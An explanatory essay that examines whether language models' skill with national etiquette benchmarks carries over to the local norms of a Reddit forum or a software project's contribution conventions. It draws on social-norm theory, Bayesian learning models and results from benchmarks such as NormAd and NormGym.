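# Whether adapting to a country's norms predicts adapting to a forum's or a software project's conventions

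## National norms, forum norms and project conventions

Social norms are the informal rules of a group, and groups of every size have them. A country has norms about table manners, an internet forum about what makes a good answer, and a software project about how to record a change to its code. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now encounter norms at all these levels. Much research tests them on national norms with cultural adaptation benchmarks, which give a model a country or culture as context and score its judgement or behaviour against that culture's norms. But an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) often posts in a single forum or contributes code to a single project, where it has to work out what one small group expects, often from scattered evidence.

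A model that handles the manners of dozens of countries may not handle the habits of one forum. Whether it does is partly an empirical question and partly a question of what "norm" and "transfer" mean.

### How Reddit and code repositories work

Reddit is a website made up of many forums, called subreddits, each with its own topic and a name that starts with "r/". Users post questions or links and comment on each other's posts, and anyone with an account can vote a post or comment up or down. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit. They write its rules, which apply in addition to Reddit's site-wide ones, and can remove a comment or ban its author. Two subreddits on similar topics may treat the same comment differently.

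A code repository holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. That history is a sequence of commits, each a set of edits with a short message describing it. An outsider who wants to change the project usually opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge some commits. The project's maintainers read it and then accept it, send it back or refuse it. Many projects keep a contribution guide that lists what maintainers expect of a pull request. Some now also keep a context file, typically named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for coding agents. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regard such files as one way to help agents follow a project's norms, but point out that a developer who writes one by hand must first identify the relevant norms and spell out where each applies.

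### What people do and what they approve of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. This definition leaves some ambiguity, because "the norm" can mean what most people do, which psychologists call the descriptive norm, or what most people approve of, which they call the injunctive norm. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) showed in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* that the two can conflict.

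In their first experiment, 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital's parking garage found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The experimenters had either littered the floor or cleaned it. In the littered garage 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. Public disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both conditions, but the evidence of what other people did was different. In some trials a member of the research team, posing as a stranger, first dropped a handbill in plain view, which drew attention to the state of the floor. In those trials 54% of drivers littered in the littered garage and 6% in the clean one, compared with 32% and 14% when the stranger merely walked past.

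There is less support for a subtler prediction by Cialdini and his co-authors, that a single piece of litter on a clean path would make people litter less by calling attention to how clean the rest was. In their second experiment, littering fell from 18% to 10%, but the drop was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again influenced littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to litter.

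A forum's comments give a newcomer evidence of what people do there, and its posted rules and moderators' removals give evidence of what they approve of. A model that imitates the most common kind of comment can therefore break a rule that the regulars all endorse.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri joins the two senses in a single definition, built from what people believe about one another. According to Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, a social norm rests on three things:

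- Empirical expectations: people believe that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group conforms.
- Normative expectations: people believe that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks they ought to conform, and may punish them if they don't.
- Conditional preference: people prefer to conform on condition that they hold both of those beliefs.

This list deliberately excludes private opinion, because people can follow a norm they dislike. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members do this, each taking the others' compliance for approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) also presents the account of Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, who count a principle as a group's norm only if a significant proportion of members themselves hold attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this. A practice that everyone follows but nobody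 privately supports would seem to count as a norm under Bicchieri's account but not under theirs.

The dispute matters for building benchmarks because a survey of members' private opinions and a record of what members enforce can produce different answer keys for the same group.

### Written rules and Lewis's conventions

According to Bicchieri, laws are formally established by the state and explicitly specify whom they bind and the penalty for breaking them. Social norms are often unspoken, nobody can date their origins, and the penalties for breaking them are things like ridicule and gossip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ryan Muldoon's argument that there is no simple way to change a social norm on purpose, whereas a legislature can change a law.

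The rules of a subreddit or a contribution guide fall somewhere in between. They are written down, a moderator or maintainer can rewrite them quickly, and someone has the formal power to enforce them. But their wording rarely settles a case by itself. If a forum demands "in-depth" answers, a newcomer still has to learn how much depth is enough, mostly by seeing which answers stay up. The useful unit of analysis is therefore the local norm, meaning any expectation, written or unwritten, that people hold in one forum or software project.

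Philosophers and programmers use "convention" differently. The philosophers' sense comes from David Lewis's 1969 book, and *Convention for One* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour, such as driving on the right in the United States, that solves a coordination problem. *Defining convention*, a set of course notes, lists the conditions he gave in a later paper: everyone conforms and believes that the others do too; the others' conformity gives each person a reason to conform; people generally prefer that others conform; some alternative would have been possible; and all of this is common knowledge in the group.

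Bicchieri uses game theory to distinguish conventions from social norms. Suppose people can greet a stranger with a bow, a handshake or palms pressed together. When everyone uses the same greeting, each person gets a payoff of 1. A lone deviant gets 0, while the others get 1 − ε, where ε is close to zero. The deviant barely harms the others, so they have little reason to punish him.

A norm of cooperation starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Once the group expects cooperation and punishes defection, mutual cooperation rises from each player's second-best outcome to the best, and defecting against a cooperator falls from best to third best. Each player now does best by matching the other's choice, so whether the norm holds depends on whether people expect it to.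 On this account, a convention needs only empirical expectations, while a norm also needs normative ones.

A single demand can combine a social norm with a Lewis convention. Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates such as web pages, requires contributors to record code changes in a changelog. This duty resembles a social norm because it is a chore done for other people's benefit. The rule that the entry goes in a file called CHANGES.rst, under a heading for unreleased changes, is closer to a Lewis convention, since another file name would have worked as well. Programmers tend to call both "conventions", using the word for any local norm about how things are done, such as a commit format or a style of comment. The question of whether models adapt to a project's conventions uses the word in this looser sense. Even a project with one maintainer can have conventions. *Convention for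 One* argues that a single person can develop them to coordinate their past and future selves.

The arbitrary part of a convention matters for transfer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), conventionalist theories usually hold that neither the nature of things nor general rational considerations settle the choice between alternatives. A thoughtful stranger might guess that a forum of historians dislikes one-line answers, but would have to look, or to have seen it before, to know that Jinja's changelog is CHANGES.rst and not CHANGELOG.md.

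### Three cases

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) introduces its cultural adaptation benchmark with a scene in which Sarah eats with her left hand, and the model must judge whether this is socially acceptable. The people of India, or at least enough of them, hold the norm against it. The benchmark takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource that several Australian organisations launched and that draws on community interviews and expert checks. The scene itself contains no place names. In one setting, a label-only condition, the model also gets the country's name and must supply the norm itself. In another, a rule-given condition, it gets the rule, "avoid eating with your left hand", and only has to apply it. A setting between them pairs the country with a general value, such as hygiene in dining. The model succeeds if it picks the right label from yes, no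 and neutral.

**Answering a question on a history forum.** According to the sidebar of r/AskHistorians, moderators remove answers that are not "in-depth and comprehensive", and the short list of rules there excludes anything less than 20 years old. The History News Network quotes a longer set of rules, which gives the forum's aim as "serious, academic-level answers". The moderators and the regulars who read and vote hold these norms, which are recorded in the written rules and in years of answers that the moderators let stand. Depending on who sets it to work, a model might be given the question and the full rules, the question and a few old threads, or only the forum's name. It succeeds if the moderators keep its comment, and they judge a whole piece of prose that the model wrote itself.

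One task that He and colleagues set coding agents was to add a case-sensitivity option to Jinja's existing "groupby" filter, a function that transforms a value inside a template. The norms are set by Jinja's maintainers, whose contribution guide requires tests, updated documentation and a changelog entry. The changelog shows where the entry goes. The agent gets the repository and a description of the new behaviour that doesn't mention the changelog. The researchers score success with functional tests of whether the code works and separate checks of whether the change follows the project's norms. On this task, one agent passed the functional tests but failed the norm checks.

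The most obvious difference between these cases is the size of the group, but the difference in what each task requires may matter more. Whoever answers the question about Sarah is told that a norm is at stake and has to judge someone else's conduct. The Jinja agent isn't told about a norm, so it has to suspect that an unmentioned requirement exists, find the guide, and follow it. The forum case is in between, since a commenter knows that rules exist but still has to write something that meets them.

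Nor does finding a norm settle where it applies. He and colleagues write a repository norm as

```
n = (r, s, c, e)
```

where r is the required behaviour, s the files or other artefacts it governs, c the condition that triggers it and e any exception. For the instruction "For new tests, use pytest", r is using pytest, s is the folder of tests, c is that the contributor is adding a new test, and e is empty. A reader who concluded that every old test must also use pytest would have r right and c wrong.

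Norms that exist only as patterns in the code are harder to identify. Several Jinja filters that reduce a list to one value, among them "first", "last" and "max", return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. Not all such filters do this, since "sum" returns its starting value, normally zero, and "join" returns an empty string. He and colleagues limit the norm to filters that select an element from their input. The gap between descriptive and injunctive norms arises here too, and an agent may have only existing behaviour to go on.

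### What "transfer" can mean

The question of whether skill with national norms transfers to forums and projects could be about a set of models, the effect of training, or the make-up of the tasks.

Predictive transfer is a fact about a set of models: those that score higher on one test also score higher on the other, beyond what general ability explains. The qualification does a lot of work, because stronger models tend to do better at most things. Suppose a set of models takes a cultural test C and a local test L, and some third measure G captures their general ability. If r stands for the correlation between two of these scores, the correlation that remains between C and L after one allows for G is

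```
r(CL, given G) = (r(CL) − r(CG) × r(LG)) / √((1 − r(CG)²) × (1 − r(LG)²))
```

If each test correlates with general ability at 0.8, and the tests have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.64. The numerator is then 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8, which is zero. The same models could therefore top both leaderboards because of general ability alone, which would not be evidence of anything specific to norms.

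To measure training transfer, a developer tests a model on a forum or a repository, trains it on the etiquette of many countries, and then tests it again to see whether it has improved. A fair test also needs a control model given the same amount of training on something unrelated, since any extra practice at following instructions might help.

A shared skill is a step that both tasks require. The clearest example is applying a stated rule to a particular case, which a model must do both when it reads "avoid eating with your left hand" and when it reads that code changes need a changelog entry. One can show that a skill is shared by breaking both tasks into steps, without comparing models' scores.

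Adapting to a country's norms and adapting to a project's conventions can require the same skill without performance on one predicting performance on the other. Suppose every current model applied stated rules almost perfectly. Both tests would require that skill, but it couldn't explain why some models scored higher than others. Those differences would come from other steps, such as knowing Indian table manners in one test and opening the contribution guide unprompted in the other.

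Scores on national norms and project conventions can also be correlated when training on one does not improve the other. A company that collects more and better text of every sort may produce a model that does well on both etiquette and Python projects, and the correlation may survive a correction for general ability if the measure of ability leaves out breadth of knowledge. Further training on etiquette need not improve that model's changelogs. Training can also carry over without making etiquette scores a good predictor of forum scores. Training on national norms might raise every model's forum score by ten points, a clear case of transfer, without changing their ranking. If the models' original etiquette scores mostly reflected how much text about each country was in their training data, those scores would still be a poor guide to which model writes better forum comments.

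Which sense of transfer matters depends on the decision. A moderator who chooses between two finished models by their etiquette scores is relying on predictive transfer, while a developer who buys etiquette data hoping to improve a coding agent is relying on training transfer. Proof of a shared skill would not justify either choice, but it would help an engineer find which step failed.

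## Which skills the tasks share, and how group size, scarce evidence and change separate them

To finish the "groupby" task properly, the Jinja agent had to do more than obey a rule. Following a norm takes five steps, and a failure at any of them may look the same to a maintainer:

1. Notice that a norm may apply.
2. Find the norm by reading, remembering or asking, or infer it from how people behave and what happens to them.
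3. Judge its scope and exceptions.
4. Apply it to the case at hand.
5. Keep to it while pursuing a task, including when it gets in the way.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, describe similar steps for robots. A robot must recognise its situation, retrieve the norms that apply, resolve any conflicts between them and use the result in its plans. When the researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene, so someone who misjudges the situation will retrieve mostly the wrong norms. The system that He and colleagues built for repositories separates finding a norm from judging its scope. It extracts some norms from documents and settings and infers others from patterns in the code, then checks each candidate's content and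 applicability before the coding agent starts work.

An etiquette question like the one about Sarah covers only some of these steps, and which ones depends on what the prompt contains.

| Step | Etiquette question, rule stated | Etiquette question, only country named | Answer on r/AskHistorians | Change to Jinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a norm | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Find or infer it | No | From memory only | Yes | Yes |
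| Judge its scope | A little | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| Apply it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep to it during a task | No | No | For one answer | Across many edits |

The wording of the question about Sarah already does the first step for the model. If the prompt names only India, the model has no guide to consult and nobody to observe. Asking for a single verdict also doesn't test whether the model would follow the rule while working on another task.

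Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, measured how much difficulty comes from finding a norm. They put a newcomer into a simulated community, such as a café drawn on a grid, with one of 50 invented norms. A norm might require everyone to leave by a particular door or queue in a zigzag. If an agent broke the norm, a red X marked that agent for all to see. The newcomer had 200 moves to work out the norm. The researchers then ran fresh episodes and counted a success only if the newcomer completed its task without a violation.

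Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. A smaller share came from misjudging the norm's scope, misapplying it or losing track of it. The best human performance for each norm averaged 88%, so newcomers can solve the task, but this is not a typical person's score.

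Because the norms are invented, a model can't rely on memory, but it has nothing else to rely on when a question names only a country. A real forum falls between these cases because a newcomer brings expectations from other forums, some of which will be right, and can improve on them by observing the new one.

### Combining a generic prior with local evidence

Suppose an agent wants to estimate a forum's approval rate for blunt jokes, meaning the share of them that the regulars approve of. It starts with a generic prior, an expectation formed from many other groups, and then sees how the regulars react to a few jokes. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible rate after the agent sees those reactions is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the reactions if that rate were the true one.

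A beta distribution is a convenient way to write down the prior. It has two parameters, α and β, which behave like counts of approvals and disapprovals that the agent has already seen. Its average is α / (α + β). As Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, set out for coin flips, the agent updates the distribution by adding the new counts to the old ones. After k approvals in n jokes,

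```
estimate = (α + k) / (α + β + n)
```

In an invented case, the generic prior puts the approval rate at 0.2 with the weight of 20 observations, so α is 4 and β is 16. An agent with this prior joins a forum of people who enjoy being rude to each other, where the true rate is 0.8, and sees the regulars approve 4 jokes out of 5. A second agent has a flat prior (α = 1, β = 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

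```
generic prior:  (4 + 4) / (20 + 5) = 0.32
flat prior:     (1 + 4) / (2 + 5)  = 0.71
```

The first agent still believes that the forum dislikes blunt jokes. If the regulars kept approving four in five, the agent would need to see 20 jokes before its estimate of the approval rate reached 0.5, and 100 before it reached 0.7.

In a typical forum, where the true rate is 0.2, the same prior is an advantage. Suppose the regulars approve 2 of the first 5 jokes, twice the usual share. The agent with the flat prior estimates 3 / 7 = 0.43, close to the share in this lucky run, while the generic prior keeps the other agent's estimate at (4 + 2) / 25 = 0.24.

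The better prior overall depends on how common unusual forums are. Suppose every forum has a true rate of either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent always sees five jokes. Averaged over all the samples it might see, the generic prior's squared error is about 0.001 in a typical forum and 0.23 in an unusual one, while the flat prior's is about 0.024 in both. The generic prior therefore has the lower average error when fewer than about one forum in ten is unusual.

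Language models follow this arithmetic only loosely. Gupta and colleagues asked several small open models to predict coin flips, and all of them favoured heads before seeing any evidence. Telling a model the coin's bias had little effect unless the model had been trained to follow instructions, but showing it example flips moved its predictions towards the correct rate. The researchers attributed most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

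*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found more problems with how models update. It tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to the middle, while the larger models' often overshot towards 0 or 1. If the same happened on the forum, some models would adjust their priors too little and others would infer too much from five jokes. Neither study tested a frontier model of 2026, and a forum is harder to interpret than coin flips, so the formula is better treated as a standard for good learning than as a description of what models do.

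### Learning how much groups differ

The figure of 0.2 is of little use to an agent in the rude forum. Knowing that a few forums are rude would help it more. Suppose it knew that one forum in ten approves 80% of blunt jokes and the rest approve 20%. Four approvals in five are 64 times as likely in a rude forum as in one of the others, so after seeing them the agent would use Bayes' rule to put the probability that its forum is rude at 0.88 and would estimate the approval rate at 0.73. After two approvals in five, it would estimate 0.22. In both forums, these estimates are more accurate than those from the generic or the flat prior on the same evidence.

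Hierarchical Bayesian models explain how a learner could acquire such knowledge. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) starts from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each bag is either all black or all white. One black marble from a new bag then justifies a confident guess that the whole bag is black. If about a quarter of the marbles in each earlier bag had been black, one black marble would be weak evidence about the rest of the new bag.

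In both cases the learner has picked up an overhypothesis, abstract knowledge about how bags differ that limits what to expect of the next one. In Kemp and colleagues' model, the learner estimates the prior's average and weight from the earlier bags. When the researchers fixed both values in advance, 20 earlier bags made no difference to predictions about a new one.

*Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020) applies the same idea to conventions. In its model of how people agree on what words mean, each speaker holds beliefs about the community as a whole and about each partner. The speaker relies on the community beliefs when meeting a new partner, then revises them after learning from that partner. *From partners to populations* (2021) uses this structure to explain how two people's private shorthand can exist alongside conventions that everyone shares. If partners are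 replaced with forums, the structure describes an agent that gets better at joining forums as it joins more of them.

A model trained on many countries might learn a similar lesson from etiquette, such as that greetings vary a great deal between groups but little within one, and could then copy the first greeting it saw in a new place with some confidence. The same overhypothesis would work for commit messages if projects are consistent internally and differ from each other, but it would work badly for jokes if a forum's members disagree among themselves. *Actively learning to learn causal relationships* (2022) reports that people readily carried overhypotheses from one problem to the next when the problems were abstractly similar. Whether countries and software projects are similar enough is an open question.

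A learner can also know many examples without having drawn the general lesson. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) makes this distinction for word learning. It cites an experiment in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape, and came to generalise by shape with new objects as well. A child could have memorised the original names without doing so. Likewise, a model could know the table manners of many countries without being able to learn those of another.

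### Small groups and scarce evidence

An agent has less evidence about a small group's norms, because the group leaves fewer examples of its conduct and outsiders write less about it. The agent is also likely to need more evidence, because the tastes of a few people can move the group's norms far from the average. Once the agent knows a norm, group size doesn't make it harder to apply. "For new tests, use pytest" means the same in a project with three maintainers as in one with three hundred.

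Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, studied how far a learner can get by watching. Their agents gather apples in a simulated landscape with orchards and a river. A learner assumes that the others share a set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests, and it updates its belief in each candidate norm by Bayes' rule:

```
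P(norm | conduct) ∝ P(conduct | norm) × P(norm)
```

If an agent gathering apples passes up ripe ones on someone else's land, a ban on taking them becomes more probable, because the agent would be expected to leave them under a ban but take them otherwise.

The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 candidate norms, five of which were in force. On average, it accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of its errors came from assuming that things that never happened were forbidden. For example, the experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden at those times. A newcomer to a forum could similarly see no jokes and conclude that they are banned.

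Duties were harder to learn than bans. The learner's average confidence that farmers must pay their cleaners reached only 0.4, probably because farmers had trouble catching up with the cleaners to pay them. In another experiment, where new agents replaced old ones, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600. Each duty applied to only one role, so a newcomer had only one or two agents to learn it from. The way agents chose which norms to follow may also have contributed to the loss of the duties. Adding a changelog entry in Jinja is also a duty that arises only on certain occasions, and someone who watches a quiet project may see few such occasions.

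Oldenburg and Tan's learner uses everything it sees, but language models do not. In *NormGym*, the models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this belief, but the model revised it only after being penalized itself. A model that learns this way in a forum would need moderators to remove its comments before it learned much, even if it could read years of accepted answers.

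Models can also copy habits that a group doesn't require. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer answered exam questions alongside a group that shared its reasoning only with those who followed a made-up rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Anyone else received the reply "No response." Newcomers with only a record of earlier rounds largely failed to learn the rule. They did better with a module, a separate model call that studied the group and edited their answers to fit. But when individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, the modules copied these along with the rule. When answers were limited to 200 words and the habits were long-winded, such as opening with a sonnet, most combinations of module and model followed the rule less often.

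The *NormGym* results are more encouraging on this point. Li and colleagues gave every background agent an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had solved perfectly. It never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms. However, testing only norms it had already solved favoured the model, and a red X is much clearer feedback than an unhelpful reply. Forums provide both kinds of feedback, since a moderator may remove a comment and explain why, or the regulars may ignore it.

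### Norms that change

Evidence about a norm also goes out of date. If each norm has a 10% chance of changing in any year, a norm that a model learned two years ago still holds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When a task depends on five such norms that change independently, the probability that all five still hold is 0.81⁵, or about 0.35. With a 1% yearly chance of change, it would be about 0.90.

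These rates are invented, and real ones have to be measured. The calculation also assumes that the rules change independently. If maintainers usually rewrote all five at once, the probability would stay near 0.81. But a pull request may have to satisfy many norms together, while the answer to an etiquette question usually depends on one. Even if norms changed equally fast in countries and in projects, outdated memory would do more damage to the pull request than to the etiquette answer.

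An agent watching a group can allow for change by giving old observations less weight. Gupta and colleagues describe a version of the beta update that multiplies both counts by a factor γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new observation. With γ = 0.9, the counts level off at a total of 10. When the researchers switched a coin's bias halfway through a run of 100 flips, this version fitted the models' predictions better than the ordinary one, so the models seem to discount older evidence somewhat. Discounting helps after a rule change, but in a quiet forum with stable norms it discards evidence that the agent can't easily replace.

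### The case for a general skill

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defines normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. This definition does not depend on the size of the group, so a model with this ability should be able to use it both at a dinner in India and in a Python project.

Learning national norms could teach part of this skill. A model that applied one country's etiquette everywhere would do badly on a test that covers dozens of countries. To do well, it must put each group's norms ahead of its own default, as an agent in the rude forum must. Exposure to many countries could also supply overhypotheses about how groups differ, which would speed up learning in any kind of group. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) draws direct parallels between such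 "learning to learn" and the way language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

A cultural benchmark may not measure this skill even if models have it. When the prompt names only a country, there are no sanctions to detect and no conduct to observe, so a lookup table would do as well as a perceptive observer. Rao and colleagues' rule-given condition is a better test of deference, because the model must follow a stated rule that may differ from its default. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect transfer between tasks that state the norm than between tasks that leave the model to supply it.

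### The case that country knowledge is memorised

The opposing argument is that a model can answer questions about countries from memory but has to discover local norms. People have written a great deal about national etiquette, and a model trained on that text can memorize the answers. Li and colleagues object to existing benchmarks of social knowledge on this ground. Wynn and colleagues add that norms vary too much between communities, and change too fast, for a model to rely on what it learned in training. Many norms are also arbitrary, so a model can't work them out by reasoning. On this view, a model with a high cultural score knows many facts, but few of them concern any particular forum.

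Training experiments offer some evidence that practice at inferring norms carries over only weakly, even to similar norms. Li and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on exercises built from 33 of their invented norms, and tested it on 17 others from the same families. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% with the best exercises. Some of that gain may have come from better navigation, since the share of task goals it completed also rose, from 23.5% to 44.1%. This suggests that practice at recalling etiquette should help even less, though a larger model or longer training might give better results.

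But models can remember the norms of forums and software projects as well as those of countries. The rules of r/AskHistorians and Jinja's contribution guide are public, and a model may have seen both in training. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could supply the prior for a norm learner, which would help wherever a group resembles others. The experiments with invented norms deliberately make this generic prior useless, so they probably overstate how hard it is to adapt to a typical forum.

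### What each argument predicts

Since general ability could make cultural and forum scores correlate under either argument, other observations would be more informative:

| Observation | If a general skill matters most | If memory matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Link between country and local scores, after allowing for general ability | Holds for obscure and new groups too | Appears only for groups that people have written much about |
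| A few local examples, in an unusual group | Models with high country scores adjust faster | Country scores make no difference, and errors lean towards the generic norm |
| Norms that changed after training | Models with high country scores notice and follow the new norm | Models follow the old norm unless the prompt states the new one |
| Training on many countries | Improves performance in forums and projects | Improves performance mainly on those countries |

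Each argument may be right about a different step. Applying a stated norm could be a general skill, while finding an unstated one could depend on memory when the group is a country and on investigation when the group is small. In that case, scores on tasks that state a country's rules should predict scores on tasks that state a forum's or project's rules, as long as models still differ in how well they apply rules. Scores on tasks that give only the country's name should be poor predictors of whether an agent will open a contribution guide that nobody has mentioned.

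## Tests that name a country

A test must present the same scenes with and without the norm stated to show how much of a model's cultural score comes from applying norms and how much from knowing them. Rao and colleagues' NormAd does this by presenting each scene with the rule, with a country and a general value, and with the country alone.

### From the Cultural Atlas to 2,633 scenes

Rao and colleagues took their norms from the Cultural Atlas's etiquette pages for 75 countries, which cover basic etiquette, eating, visiting and giving gifts. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to turn the norms into short scenes. For each country and subject, the model wrote three scenes in which a character follows a norm, three in which a character breaks one, and three to which the norm is irrelevant. It also wrote a rule of thumb for each scene and the broader value behind the rule.

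In a scene for India, Alice passes Mark a plate of food with her right hand. The rule is to pass objects with the right hand or both hands, so the correct answer is yes. In a scene for Egypt, Michael clears his plate at a dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The rule is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance, so the answer is no. In a scene for Mexico, Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly. The rule is that people may compliment the food even if they dislike it, which has nothing to do with sharing, so the answer is neutral.

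For the neutral scenes, the researchers took a norm from a distant part of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their history and their answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. GPT-4 then checked all the scenes against their rules in three rounds, and the researchers replaced those that didn't fit. After further checks, they discarded 93, leaving 2,633. Paid workers from the United States, Mexico and India examined a sample of 300 and confirmed on average 84.2% of the links between norm, rule, value, scene and label, so some of the answer key is open to dispute.

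### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The models in the original tests date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 scored highest when given the rule, at 87.6%, but the researchers warned that it might have an unfair advantage because GPT-4 models had written and checked the scenes. In their abstract, they report a best score below 82%, which is consistent with the 81.8% scored by Mistral-7B, a small open model. The three best models scored 59–63% when given a value and a country, and 51–56% when given only the country.

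Two graduate students who were given the rule scored 95.6% on 480 of the scenes. Students from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6% when given a value and their own country's name. That figure comes from only 12 scenes per country, so one more mistake would have lowered it by almost three points. Nobody measured how people do when given only a country's name.

In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a corrected release of 2,615 scenes. They used five small open models and two commercial ones, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

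| | Rule given | Value and country | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2024 samples) | 95.6% | 91.6% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 87.6% | 59–63%* | 51–56%* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| Mistral-7B (2026 rerun) | 74.5% | 61.9% | 55.7% |

*Range for the three best models, GPT-4 among them.

Going by these figures, models have made little progress when they get only a country's name. GPT-5.6 Luna did no better than Mistral-7B, whose technical report dates from 2023. But the accuracy figures combine scenes that a model can answer from the prompt with scenes that it can't.

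### Why the neutral scenes were hard

Even when given the rule, the five best models in the original study averaged only 42% on neutral scenes, while people scored 98%. Rao and colleagues suggested that models were overconfident and inclined to agree. For example, approving of Alex's generosity is a mistake because the rule about compliments doesn't apply to it. The same mistake in a forum would be enforcing a rule about answers on a comment that only asks a question.

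The test's wording caused part of the difficulty. The question is whether the character's action is acceptable, and the third option is "Neither", with no explanation, so a reader could reasonably answer that sharing lunch is acceptable. When Singh and colleagues added a clause defining "Neither", models given the rule labelled an average of 80% of neutral scenes correctly, up from 47%. More than half of this gain may have come from permission to use the option, since a vague clause that didn't define it raised the average to 66%. The definition also led models to call relevant rules irrelevant, and their accuracy on the other scenes fell by 13 points.

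The neutral scenes are close to unanswerable when the only context is a country's name. One is a story written for Austria, in which a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving. The researchers label it neutral because the rule paired with it is about dressing neatly. In the country-only condition, the prompt contains the story and the word "Peru" but not the rule, so the model has no basis for judging the rule irrelevant.

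Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled none of the neutral scenes correctly in this condition. Since 797 of the 2,615 scenes are neutral, a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would score

```
(2615 − 797) / 2615 = 69.5%
```

Gemini's 65.3% is close to that ceiling. On the scenes that a rule covers, it got 94% right, compared with 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 79% for Mistral-7B. The headline score therefore greatly understates the best current models' accuracy on national etiquette, though newer models are not always more accurate than older ones.

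Singh and colleagues also tested separately whether a model can tell if a norm applies and if an action follows it. They scored each with Youden's J, the share of positive cases a model identifies plus the share of negative cases it identifies, minus one. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect score is 1. A model that recognises 80% of irrelevant rules and 95% of relevant ones gets 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75.

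| Model | Does it apply? Rule given | Does it apply? Country alone | Is it followed? Rule given | Is it followed? Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

When the prompt states a relevant rule, the two commercial models apply it almost perfectly, so their scores differ too little to predict which would better follow a subreddit's posted rules. Gemini's lead of about three points in the rule-given condition comes entirely from neutral scenes, and GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better on the others. For strong models, then, a rule-given score mostly measures how well they judge when a norm applies, which contributors to a code repository also need to do.

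The small open models tended to confuse the two questions. When given the rule, they were on average 38 percentage points more likely to say that a norm did not apply when a character broke it than when a character followed it, although it was equally relevant in both cases. Neither commercial model showed such a gap. For one small model, Gemma-4B, the gap fell from 56 points to 15 when it was asked to write a short rationale before answering. The study included only two commercial models, so it is hard to say whether size, training or something else explains the difference.

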